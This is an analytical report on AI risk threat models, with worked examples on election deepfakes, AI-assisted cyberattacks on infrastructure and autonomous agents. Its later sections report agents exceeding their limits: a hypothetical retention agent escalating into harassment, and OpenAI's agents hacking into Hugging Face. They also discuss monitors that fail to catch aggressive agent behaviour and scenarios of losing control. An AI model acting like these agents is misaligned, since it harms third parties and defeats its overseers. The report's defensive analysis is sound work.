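Fakes can do damage even when they fool nobody. If voters know that AI can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake. Researchers call this benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend", and Bernardi and colleagues list it among the impacts of AI on elections.

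*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments on more than 15,000 American adults, who learned of a real political scandal and then read the politician's false claim that the story was fake. When participants had read about the scandal, this lie won the politician more support than silence or an apology. The lie mostly failed when they had seen a video, and it generally didn't lower their trust in the media. In a further experiment, fact-checking removed the politician's gain.

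Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that falsely calling evidence fake can work for video too. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech, supposedly while drunk. Participants then read either the politician's apology or the politician's claim that the video was a deepfake. The two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 for leadership ability on a seven-point scale when they lied, and about 3.0 when they apologised.

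The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. An apology admits the drinking, so it may have lowered the ratings by itself, and Grohmann and colleagues had no group in which the politician stayed silent. They estimate that greater doubt about the video explains only about a sixth of the difference. But they ran the experiment in early 2024, and better fakes since then may have made such doubts more common.

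### Criminal bans and proof of humanity

The first avoidance measure Bernardi and colleagues suggest is making election interference a crime, subject to free speech. That condition greatly limits what the law can cover, because the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats most of what candidates say in a campaign as protected expression, with exceptions such as hate speech. The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sees more room for rules about money and transparency, such as requiring advertisers to say who is paying or banning some paid political advertising that uses AI to target voters.

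Romania tried rules of this kind in January 2025, four months before its repeat election. An emergency ordinance made labels compulsory on all campaign content and set short deadlines for complaints about online violations. The main international observers reported in ODIHR's *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025) that the authorities disagreed about who had to use the labels. The resulting penalties were inconsistent and may have discouraged legitimate activism. Meanwhile, fake accounts and other "inauthentic behaviour" flourished. The rules seem to have restricted some free speech without providing much protection.

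Bernardi and colleagues also suggest that social media platforms require proof that a real person is behind each new account. In Romania, TikTok removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts, but reported this only after the court had annulled the election. A check at registration might have made such a network much more expensive to build. It would not stop real people from posting text that an AI system has written for them. Some of the manipulation also comes from the campaigns themselves. ODIHR's observers were concerned about candidates' inauthentic behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

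### Awareness, provenance and detection

Public awareness campaigns are the first defence on Bernardi and colleagues' list. They are an active measure in Haddon's sense because every voter has to stay alert. Hackenburg's participants were very bad at noticing false claims, but they had no training, so a good campaign might help. However, a campaign that teaches people any video could be fake also gives dishonest politicians an excuse to dismiss real ones. Grohmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that awareness of misinformation can make people doubt accurate information too.

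Provenance records, which cameras and editing software attach to a picture, avoid this problem because they help people confirm what is genuine. A newspaper that publishes a damaging video with an intact record has a good answer to a politician who calls it a deepfake. The records are less useful for a clip filmed on an old phone. They also can't authenticate a written account of something nobody filmed, but Schiff and colleagues found that falsely calling a story fake works best against written reports.

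Detection tools let a platform remove AI-generated content, label it or attach a correction, such as the user-written Community Notes on X. A label should help against a fake recording, because a recording is only evidence if it is real. Labels probably help less against arguments, which can be equally good whoever wrote them, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. Corrections look more promising, given that fact-checking eliminated the liar's dividend in an experiment. But everyone in the relevant group of an experiment sees the correction, whereas many people on a social network will have scrolled past the content before the correction appears.

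### Romania reruns an election

As a remedy, Bernardi and colleagues suggest transparent investigations and, in extreme cases with robust evidence, a new election. Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. OSW's *Romania Constitutional Court annuls presidential election* (2024) puts average poll support for Călin Georgescu, an independent, at about 5 per cent. He came first with 23 per cent of the vote, and Elena Lasconi came second with 19 per cent.

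The Constitutional Court of Romania ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the authorities released previously secret intelligence reports. On 6 December, two days before the scheduled run-off and with Romanians abroad already voting, the Court annulled the election and ordered the government to restart the whole process.

According to the Venice Commission's summary, the Court gave two main grounds. One was that the campaign had used digital technologies and AI in ways hidden from voters, manipulating them and disadvantaging other candidates. The other was that undeclared sources had funded campaigning.

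AI appears in the ruling, but there is little public evidence that synthetic media decided the vote. ODIHR sums up the grounds as coordinated manipulation on social networks and financial violations, without mentioning AI. According to TikTok, the network it removed had mostly promoted the AUR party, and Georgescu only "to a smaller extent". His jump from 5 per cent in the polls to 23 per cent of the vote doesn't measure manipulation either, since polls can miss a candidate's real support. The Romanian case is much more useful for studying annulment as a remedy than for judging the threat of AI manipulation.

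The May 2025 rerun was well administered. ODIHR's observers found that both voting days were calm and orderly and that voters had a real choice. Nicușor Dan won the run-off against AUR's George Simion with 53.6 per cent of the vote.

But the new election had much the same problem as the old one. The observers reported that inauthentic accounts had amplified or suppressed both candidates' messages, that disinformation had circulated widely, and that the platforms' measures were still ineffective. Election officials had also rejected two would-be candidates, including Georgescu, based on earlier court rulings rather than explicit legal provisions. ODIHR criticised this basis as open to arbitrary use. After losing, Simion alleged foreign interference and asked the Court to act, but it dismissed his complaint as unfounded.

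The annulment angered people well beyond Georgescu's supporters. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off through no fault of her own, called it "trampling on democracy". OSW, a research centre in Warsaw, considered the evidence vague and the procedure doubtful. More than 200 people or groups asked the courts to undo the ruling, and ten days before the new vote a regional court briefly suspended it. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Competitive Romanian presidential run-off but campaign marred by hostile rhetoric* (2025) also lists regulatory gaps and the institutions' fragmented responses among the things that affected public trust. This suggests that the annulment reduced trust somewhat, but none of it measures by how much, or how much Romania would have lost by letting the result stand.

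The Court's president still defends the ruling. In Romania Insider's *Head of Romanian Constitutional Court explains decision to annul 2024 presidential elections* (2026), she claims the Venice Commission's backing, but the Commission expressly declined to examine the decision. It did set out general standards, including that a ruling like this should state the violations and the evidence precisely and must not rest on classified intelligence alone. Declassifying the reports partly met this standard, but prosecutors opened their criminal investigation of Georgescu's campaign only on 26 February, almost twelve weeks after the Court annulled the vote. An investigation can do more to build trust if people see its results before the decision.

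### When the initial harm is a belief

Courts have annulled elections before, usually because of problems they could count. If officials lose 500 ballots, the loss may have changed the result if the winning margin is 300, but could not have if it is 5,000. The Venice Commission points out that the effect of a campaign violation is much harder to establish. Georgescu would have missed the run-off if he had lost about four of his 23 percentage points, or somewhat fewer if his rivals had gained them. A recount can't show how many of his voters would have chosen someone else without the hidden campaign, and the voters themselves may not know.

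The decision then depends almost entirely on the standard of proof. The Commission thinks that requiring proof of an effect on the result would be too strict, and that it should be enough if serious irregularities may have affected it. This rule is sensible for lost ballots, but in a close race it is nearly always true that online persuasion may have affected the result. In Romania, the third-placed candidate was less than half a percentage point behind Lasconi, so even a tiny effect could have changed who reached the run-off.

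The Commission adds that annulling an election must do less harm than accepting the result. A rough formula shows what this involves. Let $q$ be the probability that manipulation changed the outcome, $r$ the probability that a rerun would put this right, $H$ the harm of letting a distorted result stand, and $A$ the harm the annulment itself does, including the loss of trust. A rerun is worth holding if

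$$q \times r \times H > A.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $H$ is 100, $A$ is 25, $q$ is 40 per cent and $r$ is 50 per cent. The left side is then 20, and the rerun does more harm than good. If the government first dealt with the fake accounts and raised $r$ to 80 per cent, the left side would be 32, and the rerun would be worth holding. In this framework a remedy normally comes after defence has failed, but a rerun also needs working defences, and Romania built few of them in the five months it had.

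Nobody knows the real values, and $A$ is especially troublesome because it is the same kind of damage that the remedy is supposed to repair. Manipulation harms a democracy partly by making people doubt that their votes decide who governs. A court that cancels their votes gives them another reason for doubt, and a hostile state might be satisfied whether the court cancels the votes or lets the result stand.

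One way around the problem is to define the initial harm as something easier to observe, such as a violation of someone's rights. Hidden funding arguably violates the other candidates' right to compete on equal terms, and investigators can trace a payment without knowing what any voter believed. The Romanian Court took a similar approach when it relied on undeclared money and unequal opportunities. This makes the harm much easier to prove, but it doesn't show that the harm was large. A campaign can break the rules and persuade hardly anyone, in which case a fine would be a better response than a new election.

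## Worked example: AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure

A blackout is much easier to observe and verify than a manipulated belief. The main difficulty with infrastructure is that attackers with AI may find and use weaknesses faster than the owners of old equipment can fix them.

Critical infrastructure means systems that a society can't do without, such as power, healthcare and communications. Bernardi and colleagues describe a threat model in which a small non-state group, such as a terrorist organisation, uses AI to attack one of these systems. Such a group may be more willing than a state to attack because it has less to fear from retaliation. The initial harm is that the system goes offline or suffers lasting damage. The impact could include deaths, economic losses and even conflict between states.

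States have already attacked critical infrastructure without AI, cutting off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damaging Iran's nuclear programme. The threat model therefore depends on whether AI gives much weaker groups a similar ability.

### What AI can do on a test range

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from looking around it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a few weeks later, a newer version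 of Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a range that focuses on the computers controlling industrial equipment.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected the range to withstand every model released in 2026. But two models solved it before the year ended.

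| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

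Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which a small group could easily afford.

However, the tests made some things easier for the models. On the two earlier ranges, the models started with network access and faced no defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off alarms. The lack of a penalty matters a great deal in a long attack. If each of 32 steps independently has a 2 per cent chance of triggering an alarm that someone acts on at once, the attacker finishes undisturbed 52 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent per step, this falls to 19 per cent.

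Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but still no security staff or AI system responding to the attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also only had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, which falls far short of shutting down a power station.

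Other differences may make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten systems and no real users to make mistakes. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber security agency, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into the networks of some British organisations on their own. But he says the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team.

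### What attackers have done with it

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models break into computer systems with little human help. He meant it for authorised security testing, but attackers were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* lists energy, healthcare and telecommunications among the targeted sectors. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run several attacks at once, and that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

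These attackers succeed far less often than the models did on Zero Energy. One Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and broke into at least nine, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Another group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer systems through a backup company, and investigators have identified at least 162 successes. These are success rates of roughly 1 in 22 and 1 in 14, though some victims may not have noticed yet. Such low rates can still be worthwhile because cheap automation lets attackers make so many attempts.

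In the closest recent case to an attack on infrastructure, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration units in around 700 French supermarkets on the night of 11 October 2026, then struck shops in several other countries on 2 November. The French foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Report's *France accuses Iran of orchestrating cyberattacks on European supermarkets* (2026), so the hackers were probably not a small independent group.

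AI's role is also unproven. The US Treasury secretary claimed that Iran had used a Chinese model, but Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence. The attackers may not have needed AI. A security executive in Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* says they got in through controllers that were reachable from the internet and ran outdated software.

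This fits what the NCSC has seen more generally. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but said that the weaknesses were old and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. For infrastructure, the agency's warning is still a forecast. It considers AI-powered malware "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. (Ransomware locks an organisation's data until it pays.)

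### Avoidance: arrests, sanctions and disconnection

Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements that help countries detect, track and prosecute cyberterrorists. So far, the best result against ARTEX users is the arrest of seven suspects from a South Korean gang. Police say the gang attacked more than 90 organisations and stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. The arrests presumably stopped this gang, but they don't show whether anyone else was deterred. A gang in one country is also easier to prosecute than attackers whose own government shelters or employs them.

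Prosecution is of little use against a state. France summoned Iran's ambassador and promised European sanctions, which may discourage another attack but are unlikely to bring the people responsible to trial. Threats have even less effect on terrorists who don't expect to survive or don't care about prison.

Denying attackers an opportunity works whether or not they fear the consequences. The NCSC advises organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, and to disconnect old ones that nobody can patch or monitor. But disconnecting a system also removes the benefits of remote access. Supermarkets, for example, connect their refrigerators to notice faults before food spoils, save energy and let technicians make repairs remotely. A shop that disconnects them is safer from hackers but may lose more food to ordinary breakdowns. It could keep most of the benefit by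 leaving the sensors connected and requiring someone on site to change the temperature.

### Defence: AI that finds flaws

Bernardi and colleagues hope that AI can find and patch flaws before attackers use them, and cite DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in which an AI system repaired SQLite. Defenders have since tried this on systems they use.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test in which several models searched a copy of AISI's own research platform for weaknesses. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a way to reach other people's data. The route combined five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in model use, and AISI then fixed the problem.

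Having models read the source code took the least effort to start but the most human time. The models produced many alarming reports, some of which described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented, and only experienced engineers could sort them. The British government's Project DROMOS faces a similar task, since its pilot found hundreds of "potential issues" in government code, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. If AI finds 100 genuine flaws a month and engineers can fix 20, the list of unfixed flaws grows by 80 a month, and anyone who steals it learns where the system is vulnerable.

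The exercise also tested AISI's monitoring systems. A basic commercial system detected nothing, while a more advanced one flagged some of the model's more aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to obtain other users' credentials. Monitoring can therefore detect an AI attacker, but some systems may miss it.

### From a known flaw to a protected system

A software flaw stays dangerous until someone has written a patch, tested it and installed it on each affected machine. The PHP2Shell flaws show how much can go wrong before then. Researchers working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found that an attacker could use these two flaws in PHP, a programming language, to take over a server. PHP runs on the servers of about 70 per cent of websites and in many internal tools and network devices.

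| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early August | Researchers find the flaws and build working exploits |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 21 October, about 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees the first of several demonstration exploits that day |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases a patch and the flaws become public |
| Within 45 minutes | The internet company Cloudflare sees tens of thousands of attempts |
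| Within two hours | Hundreds of thousands of attempts |
| That evening | Millions of attempts |

These times come mostly from statements by Amazon and Cloudflare reproduced in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP* (Richter, 2026). Defenders had a head start of more than two months, yet the first known attempt came four days before the patch, so even an owner who installed the patch immediately would have been exposed for those four days. Nobody has established how the attacker learned of the flaws. In 2025 the NCSC had warned that attackers needed only days to exploit a newly discovered flaw and that AI could reduce this to hours (City AM, *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure*).

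Writing the patch was slow partly because PHP's maintainers had to avoid breaking software that depends on PHP. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, they had known of the underlying problem for two years and debated how to fix it. The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. People had judged the problem too hard to exploit, but AI has since made it feasible.

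Installing the patch was even harder, because the official fix covered only recent versions of PHP. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reports that the fix left out over a third of PHP websites, while Tom's Hardware says that 73 per cent of installations used versions without active support. Volunteers and companies began adapting the fix for some older versions the same day, but by one estimate more than 800,000 internet hosts run versions too old to ever receive one.

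It is still unclear how many of the millions of attempts succeeded, or how much damage they did. Three days after the release, the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack. The following week, the US cyber security agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. By then, researchers had watched attackers run code on decoy servers. Victims often discover a break-in only weeks or months later.

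The supermarket attacks were a similar case on a smaller scale. After the October attack, a Belgian refrigeration company started securing its customers' units. The company told the news agency AFP that about 10 per cent were still not fixed three weeks later, and that some of those were in shops attackers hit in November (Khaleej Times, *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe forcing food disposal*, 2026). The work was too slow for some of its customers. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours.

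### Who gains more from the same tool?

A rough inequality shows when searching for flaws helps defenders. Suppose attackers would have found a certain flaw on their own with probability $a$. If they find it first, every system with the flaw is exposed. If defenders find it and publish a patch, attackers can study the patch and learn what it repairs. By the time they attack, a share $f$ of the systems has protection and the rest are exposed. The search then reduces expected exposure if

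$$1 - f < a.$$

If defenders protect 65 per cent of systems in time, the search helps when attackers had more than a 35 per cent chance of finding the flaw anyway. If defenders protect only 27 per cent, it helps only when that chance was above 73 per cent. These two values of $f$ roughly match the conflicting figures for PHP, if we generously assume that everyone who could install the official patch did so immediately.

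Nobody knows $a$ for PHP2Shell, but it was probably high. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* explains that OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found the flaws independently with AI tools. Criminals may have weaker models and less money, but NCSC's Haigh expects openly available models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber skills during 2027. As $a$ rises, leaving flaws unexamined becomes a worse choice, even for defenders who are slow to patch.

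Defenders can improve their side of the inequality by raising $f$, and they have some advantages. They can read their own source code, test a fix privately and sometimes protect many systems at once. Cloudflare switched on a firewall rule against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the flaws became public, and it also covered customers on free plans. The rule was a passive measure in Haddon's sense, since owners of small websites didn't have to do anything. But it only gains time, because it can miss a new version of the attack and leaves the flaw in place.

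An attacker gains more from the same AI tool when the equipment is old, when its owner doesn't know it is online, or when repairs interrupt an essential service. Infrastructure often has all three problems. A software company can update millions of browsers overnight, but a water company may have to send a technician to each pumping station. AI that finds flaws faster does little for the water company until the company has more technicians or newer pumps.

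### Remedy: keeping services running

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected a cyberattack on the night of 26 November 2026. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reports that the department took a range of services offline as a precaution, but payments continued as normal. People had more trouble making new claims or changing existing ones. According to Head Topics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack*, the department brought in over 1,000 extra staff to answer its phones but still asked people to call only in an emergency.

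It also promised not to cut the benefits of anyone who missed an appointment or failed to report a change because of the attack. This costs little and may be the most useful remedy for someone living from one payment to the next. The prime minister said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions against treating this as a completed forensic finding. The remedies would have worked the same way if a human hacker had carried out the attack without AI.

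Much of the disruption came from the department's own decision to switch systems off. The British government also took 32 services offline during the PHP2Shell emergency, largely as a precaution. If the initial harm is an outage, a precautionary shutdown causes some of the harm it is meant to prevent. Shutting down makes sense when a short outage now avoids a much longer one, and the choice is easier if the essential part of a service can run without the rest.

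Backups and restart drills depend on each other in the same way. Suppose a hospital has fuel for 48 hours of backup power and the grid operator needs 72 hours to restore electricity. The hospital would be without power for 24 hours. Drills that shorten the restoration to 60 hours would halve that gap, and drills that shorten it to 48 hours would remove it. More fuel would also keep the hospital running, unless attackers have damaged something else it needs, such as its water supply. An Athens butcher had a simpler backup. His staff noticed the rising temperature at the start of their shift, and a technician regained control within two hours. The butcher lost no meat, while supermarkets elsewhere threw away tons of food.

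Compensation can stop a loss from ruining the people who suffer it, though it can't restore the service. Cyberattacks are hard to insure because one attack can hit many customers at once. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 2 per cent chance a year of losing €20,000 worth of food. The expected loss is €4 million a year. If the shops' losses are independent, around 200 shops claim each year, and an insurer can easily plan for that. If the whole risk comes from a single attack on a controller they all use, the insurer pays nothing in most years and €200 million about once in 50 years. One reason for a government to share this risk is that it can absorb such a loss more easily than most insurers. Before doing so, it could reasonably require the shops to replace their unsupported controllers.

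## AI decision-makers and autonomous agents: harm without a misuser

The election and infrastructure examples involved somebody who wanted to do harm, but AI can also do serious harm when nobody wants it to. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that runs an autonomous agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. The company tells the agent to reduce customer cancellations. The agent finds that messages that make people feel guilty work, and it sends more of them until they amount to harassment.

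The five stages still apply, but the third looks different because the company is using the agent to keep customers, and nobody chose to harass them. Bernardi and colleagues offer a broader term for this stage, "operation", which fits better and also covers cases with no user.

Without a misuser, no opponent is studying the defences, so a spending limit that works this year will probably work next year. But an agent that searches for any way to meet its goal can get past a rule without anyone intending it to. If a company bans guilt-inducing messages, its agent may find that frightening ones work just as well.

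### How important decisions pass to AI

In their third threat model, Bernardi and colleagues describe institutions that gradually hand over their decisions to AI. They suggest that AI could eventually replace company directors, government policy-makers and military commanders. A simple comparison of costs and benefits favours an AI system whenever it seems cheaper or better than a person. Relying on AI can also lead institutions to rely on it more. As AI systems produce work and records that people can't easily check, institutions may turn to AI auditors, and then people no longer understand the checking either.

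The initial harm is that AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, and nobody is in a position to oversee them effectively. This does not fit the paper's definition of an initial harm well, since an unsupervised system that sets a hospital's budget well may leave nobody worse off and violate no rights. But people have lost the ability to notice and correct a bad decision, and they may not realize this until they need to correct one.

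The harms from AI systems range from biased decisions in criminal justice to military decisions that escalate a conflict. People may also lose skills they no longer practise. In the worst case, the systems' aims conflict with human ones and people permanently lose control of society.

Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI could make better decisions than people on average and still sometimes make much worse ones. In an invented example, an agency's staff get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and each mistake costs $10,000, for a total of $1 million. An AI system gets only 40 wrong, but one of those mistakes costs $2 million and the other 39 cost $10,000 each, for a total of $2.39 million. If many agencies buy the same system, they could all make the expensive mistake at about the same time.

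### Limits on automation

Avoidance here means keeping some decisions away from AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators limit automation in certain high-stakes industries and government roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as new drugs must go through trials first.

Testing AI systems in trials before approval, as regulators do with drugs, could take a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that a system causes a disaster in fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions, a regulator would need about 30,000 representative decisions without a disaster. A large benefits agency might collect those fairly quickly, but no army can stage 30,000 realistic crises. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a model, and the old trial may then provide little evidence about the new version.

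### Does human review catch errors?

The first defence on the list is to require human oversight of certain high-stakes decisions, as a 2023 US bill proposed for launching nuclear weapons. This is similar to limiting automation, because in both cases the AI can't act alone. But with oversight the AI still prepares the decision, so the protection depends on whether the reviewer notices its mistakes.

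Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, cite research going back to the 1990s on people's tendency to trust automated systems without checking them enough. They add that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, just as few internet users read terms of service.

Experts also overlook problems with AI systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were exploiting security flaws. Failing to monitor agents isn't quite the same as approving a bad decision, but OpenAI had far more expertise than most institutions that will have to review AI decisions.

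Review becomes harder as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 100 are harmful. Monitoring software flags 90 of the harmful decisions, along with 5 per cent of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reviewer then has 585 flagged decisions to check, of which 495 are false alarms. At five minutes per decision, this takes her almost 49 hours. If she starts approving flagged decisions after a glance and catches only a third of the 90 harmful ones, she and the software together stop 30 of the original 100.

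One way to reduce the load is to send people only the cases the software is unsure about. Microsoft recommends something like this for security teams, letting software act on some detections automatically so that analysts can concentrate on ambiguous cases. But if the software is confident in a wrong decision, that decision will never be sent to a person. Having someone also check a random sample of the confident decisions would help. If 1 per cent of them are wrong, a careful check of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. The sample would reveal that the system has a problem, though most of the errors would still get through.

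Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted automated system could do the reviewing instead, and expect that AI could eventually catch problems better than people do. That may be right, but relying on such a system brings back the dependence on AI auditors that the human reviewer was supposed to prevent.

### Audits, whistleblowers and removal

Bernardi and colleagues also propose rigorous audits of provisional AI decisions before anyone acts on them, with other people testing the audits by trying to defeat them. One simple test is to plant errors. If auditors find 6 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing most of the real ones too. If they also find 15 real errors, there may be around 50 in total, assuming the planted ones were about as hard to find.

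The value of an audit also depends on how independent the auditors are and what they are asked to examine. Chan and colleagues describe TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them at all. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. Even a competent auditor can be given too narrow a brief. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents had already been probing Hugging Face in May.

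Whistleblower protection could help where checks have become a formality, because employees often know that the reviewer approves everything. It helps much less if no employee understands the decisions well enough to see what is wrong with them.

The remedy is to remove a harmful AI system from its position. Bernardi and colleagues compare this with competition authorities, which act against corporate decisions that hurt consumers. They also recommend shared incident reports, so that institutions can connect failures that look isolated. Removal works only if somebody can take over. If a company has relied on AI to set its prices for ten years and nobody remembers how to do it, switching off the system could do more damage than leaving it on. The company would have to keep some people in practice at setting prices, as a hospital does when it rehearses working with paper records.

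### Deterring the operator

Agents make the problem more immediate because they can send messages, spend money and run programs without waiting for anyone to act on their advice. Denying an agent the means to cause harm still works, since an agent without access to a bank account can't withdraw money from it. Threats of punishment don't work in the ordinary way, because an agent has no money of its own to lose and can't be imprisoned. A developer could train an agent to follow the law, but this would be a capability-modifying intervention.

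Punishment can still influence the operator, the person or company that runs the agent. Let $k$ be the yearly cost of a precaution, $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm, $D$ the size of the harm, and $t$ the chance that the victim identifies the operator and collects full compensation. The precaution benefits society if $k < \Delta p \times D$, but it saves the operator money only if

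$$k < t \times \Delta p \times D.$$

Suppose a $60,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $10 million loss from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It is well worth having because it prevents $150,000 of expected harm. But if victims win compensation only 20 per cent of the time, the precaution saves the operator $30,000 in expected damages, and an operator who cares only about money won't pay for it. If victims win half the time, it saves $75,000, and the same operator will pay. Courts could compensate for a low success rate by awarding higher damages, but they can't collect more than the operator and its insurer have, so a start-up worth $1 million has little more to fear from a $1 billion disaster than from a $1 million one.

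Someone also has to decide who is liable. Chan and colleagues note that the employee who used the agent, the manager who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them could all bear some responsibility, and that identifying them doesn't settle how to divide it. Liability also gives operators a reason to keep quiet when they discover that their agent has harmed a stranger. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, though they think accountability will probably also require government intervention.

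### Identifiers, logs and reversible transactions

Chan and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for external systems and protocols that shape how agents interact with the world. They consider it part of adaptation and compare it to traffic lights, whereas changing the agent itself is more like training the driver. The table covers the parts most relevant to accidents, along with activity logs, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend.

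| Measure | How it works | Main contribution | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent to a person or company that answers for it | Avoidance, by making liability more credible | Reduces anonymity and creates data that thieves can steal |
| Agent identifier | Gives each running copy of an agent its own code | Remedy, by helping responders find and stop the right agent | Only helps if other services recognise the code |
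| Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic from other traffic | Defence, by letting a service shut out agents but not people | Agents may use the ordinary route |
| Oversight layer | Holds up risky actions until a person or another system approves | Defence | Reviewers may stop paying attention |
| Activity log | Records what the agent did | Remedy, by helping investigators | The victim usually can't see it |
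| Rollback | Cancels or reverses an action | Remedy | Can't undo an injury |

Identity binding links an AI agent to the verified identity of its operator, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The public doesn't need to see the operator's name. A trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only under certain conditions, such as legal action. Keeping the name private matters because anonymity also protects whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas.

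An agent identifier is more specific than an operator's identity, since one operator may run thousands of agents. If an agent splits a task among several others, the identifier can link their actions to the original agent. Existing methods don't do this well, because several users may share an internet address, and the token that lets an agent into one service doesn't show what it does on another.

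A rollback reverses an agent's action. If an agent orders 500 printers instead of 5, for example, the shop can cancel the sale. Shops may resist a rule that requires this, because they can't plan their stock if agents' orders keep disappearing. An operator who can always reverse mistakes also has less reason to prevent them, so Chan and colleagues suggest making operators pay a premium or part of each loss. A rollback comes too late if the agent has published someone's medical records, because deleting the page doesn't make readers forget what they saw.

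Oversight layers and rollbacks can help a single company that adopts them, while identifiers become useful only when many other organisations recognise them. A company with a small budget should therefore probably start with the first two.

### Tracing an agent from the outside

A victim who sees only the harmful messages usually can't tell whose agent sent them. The firm that hosts the underlying model, the vendor, has logs linked to customers' accounts but doesn't know which of its many sessions did the harm. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two:

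1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive signal, called a canary, into something the agent will read. It could be an unusual reference number in a reply to a message.
3. It notes roughly when the agent read the signal and asks the vendor to search its logs for that period.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and account. It can then warn the operator, suspend the agent or preserve evidence.

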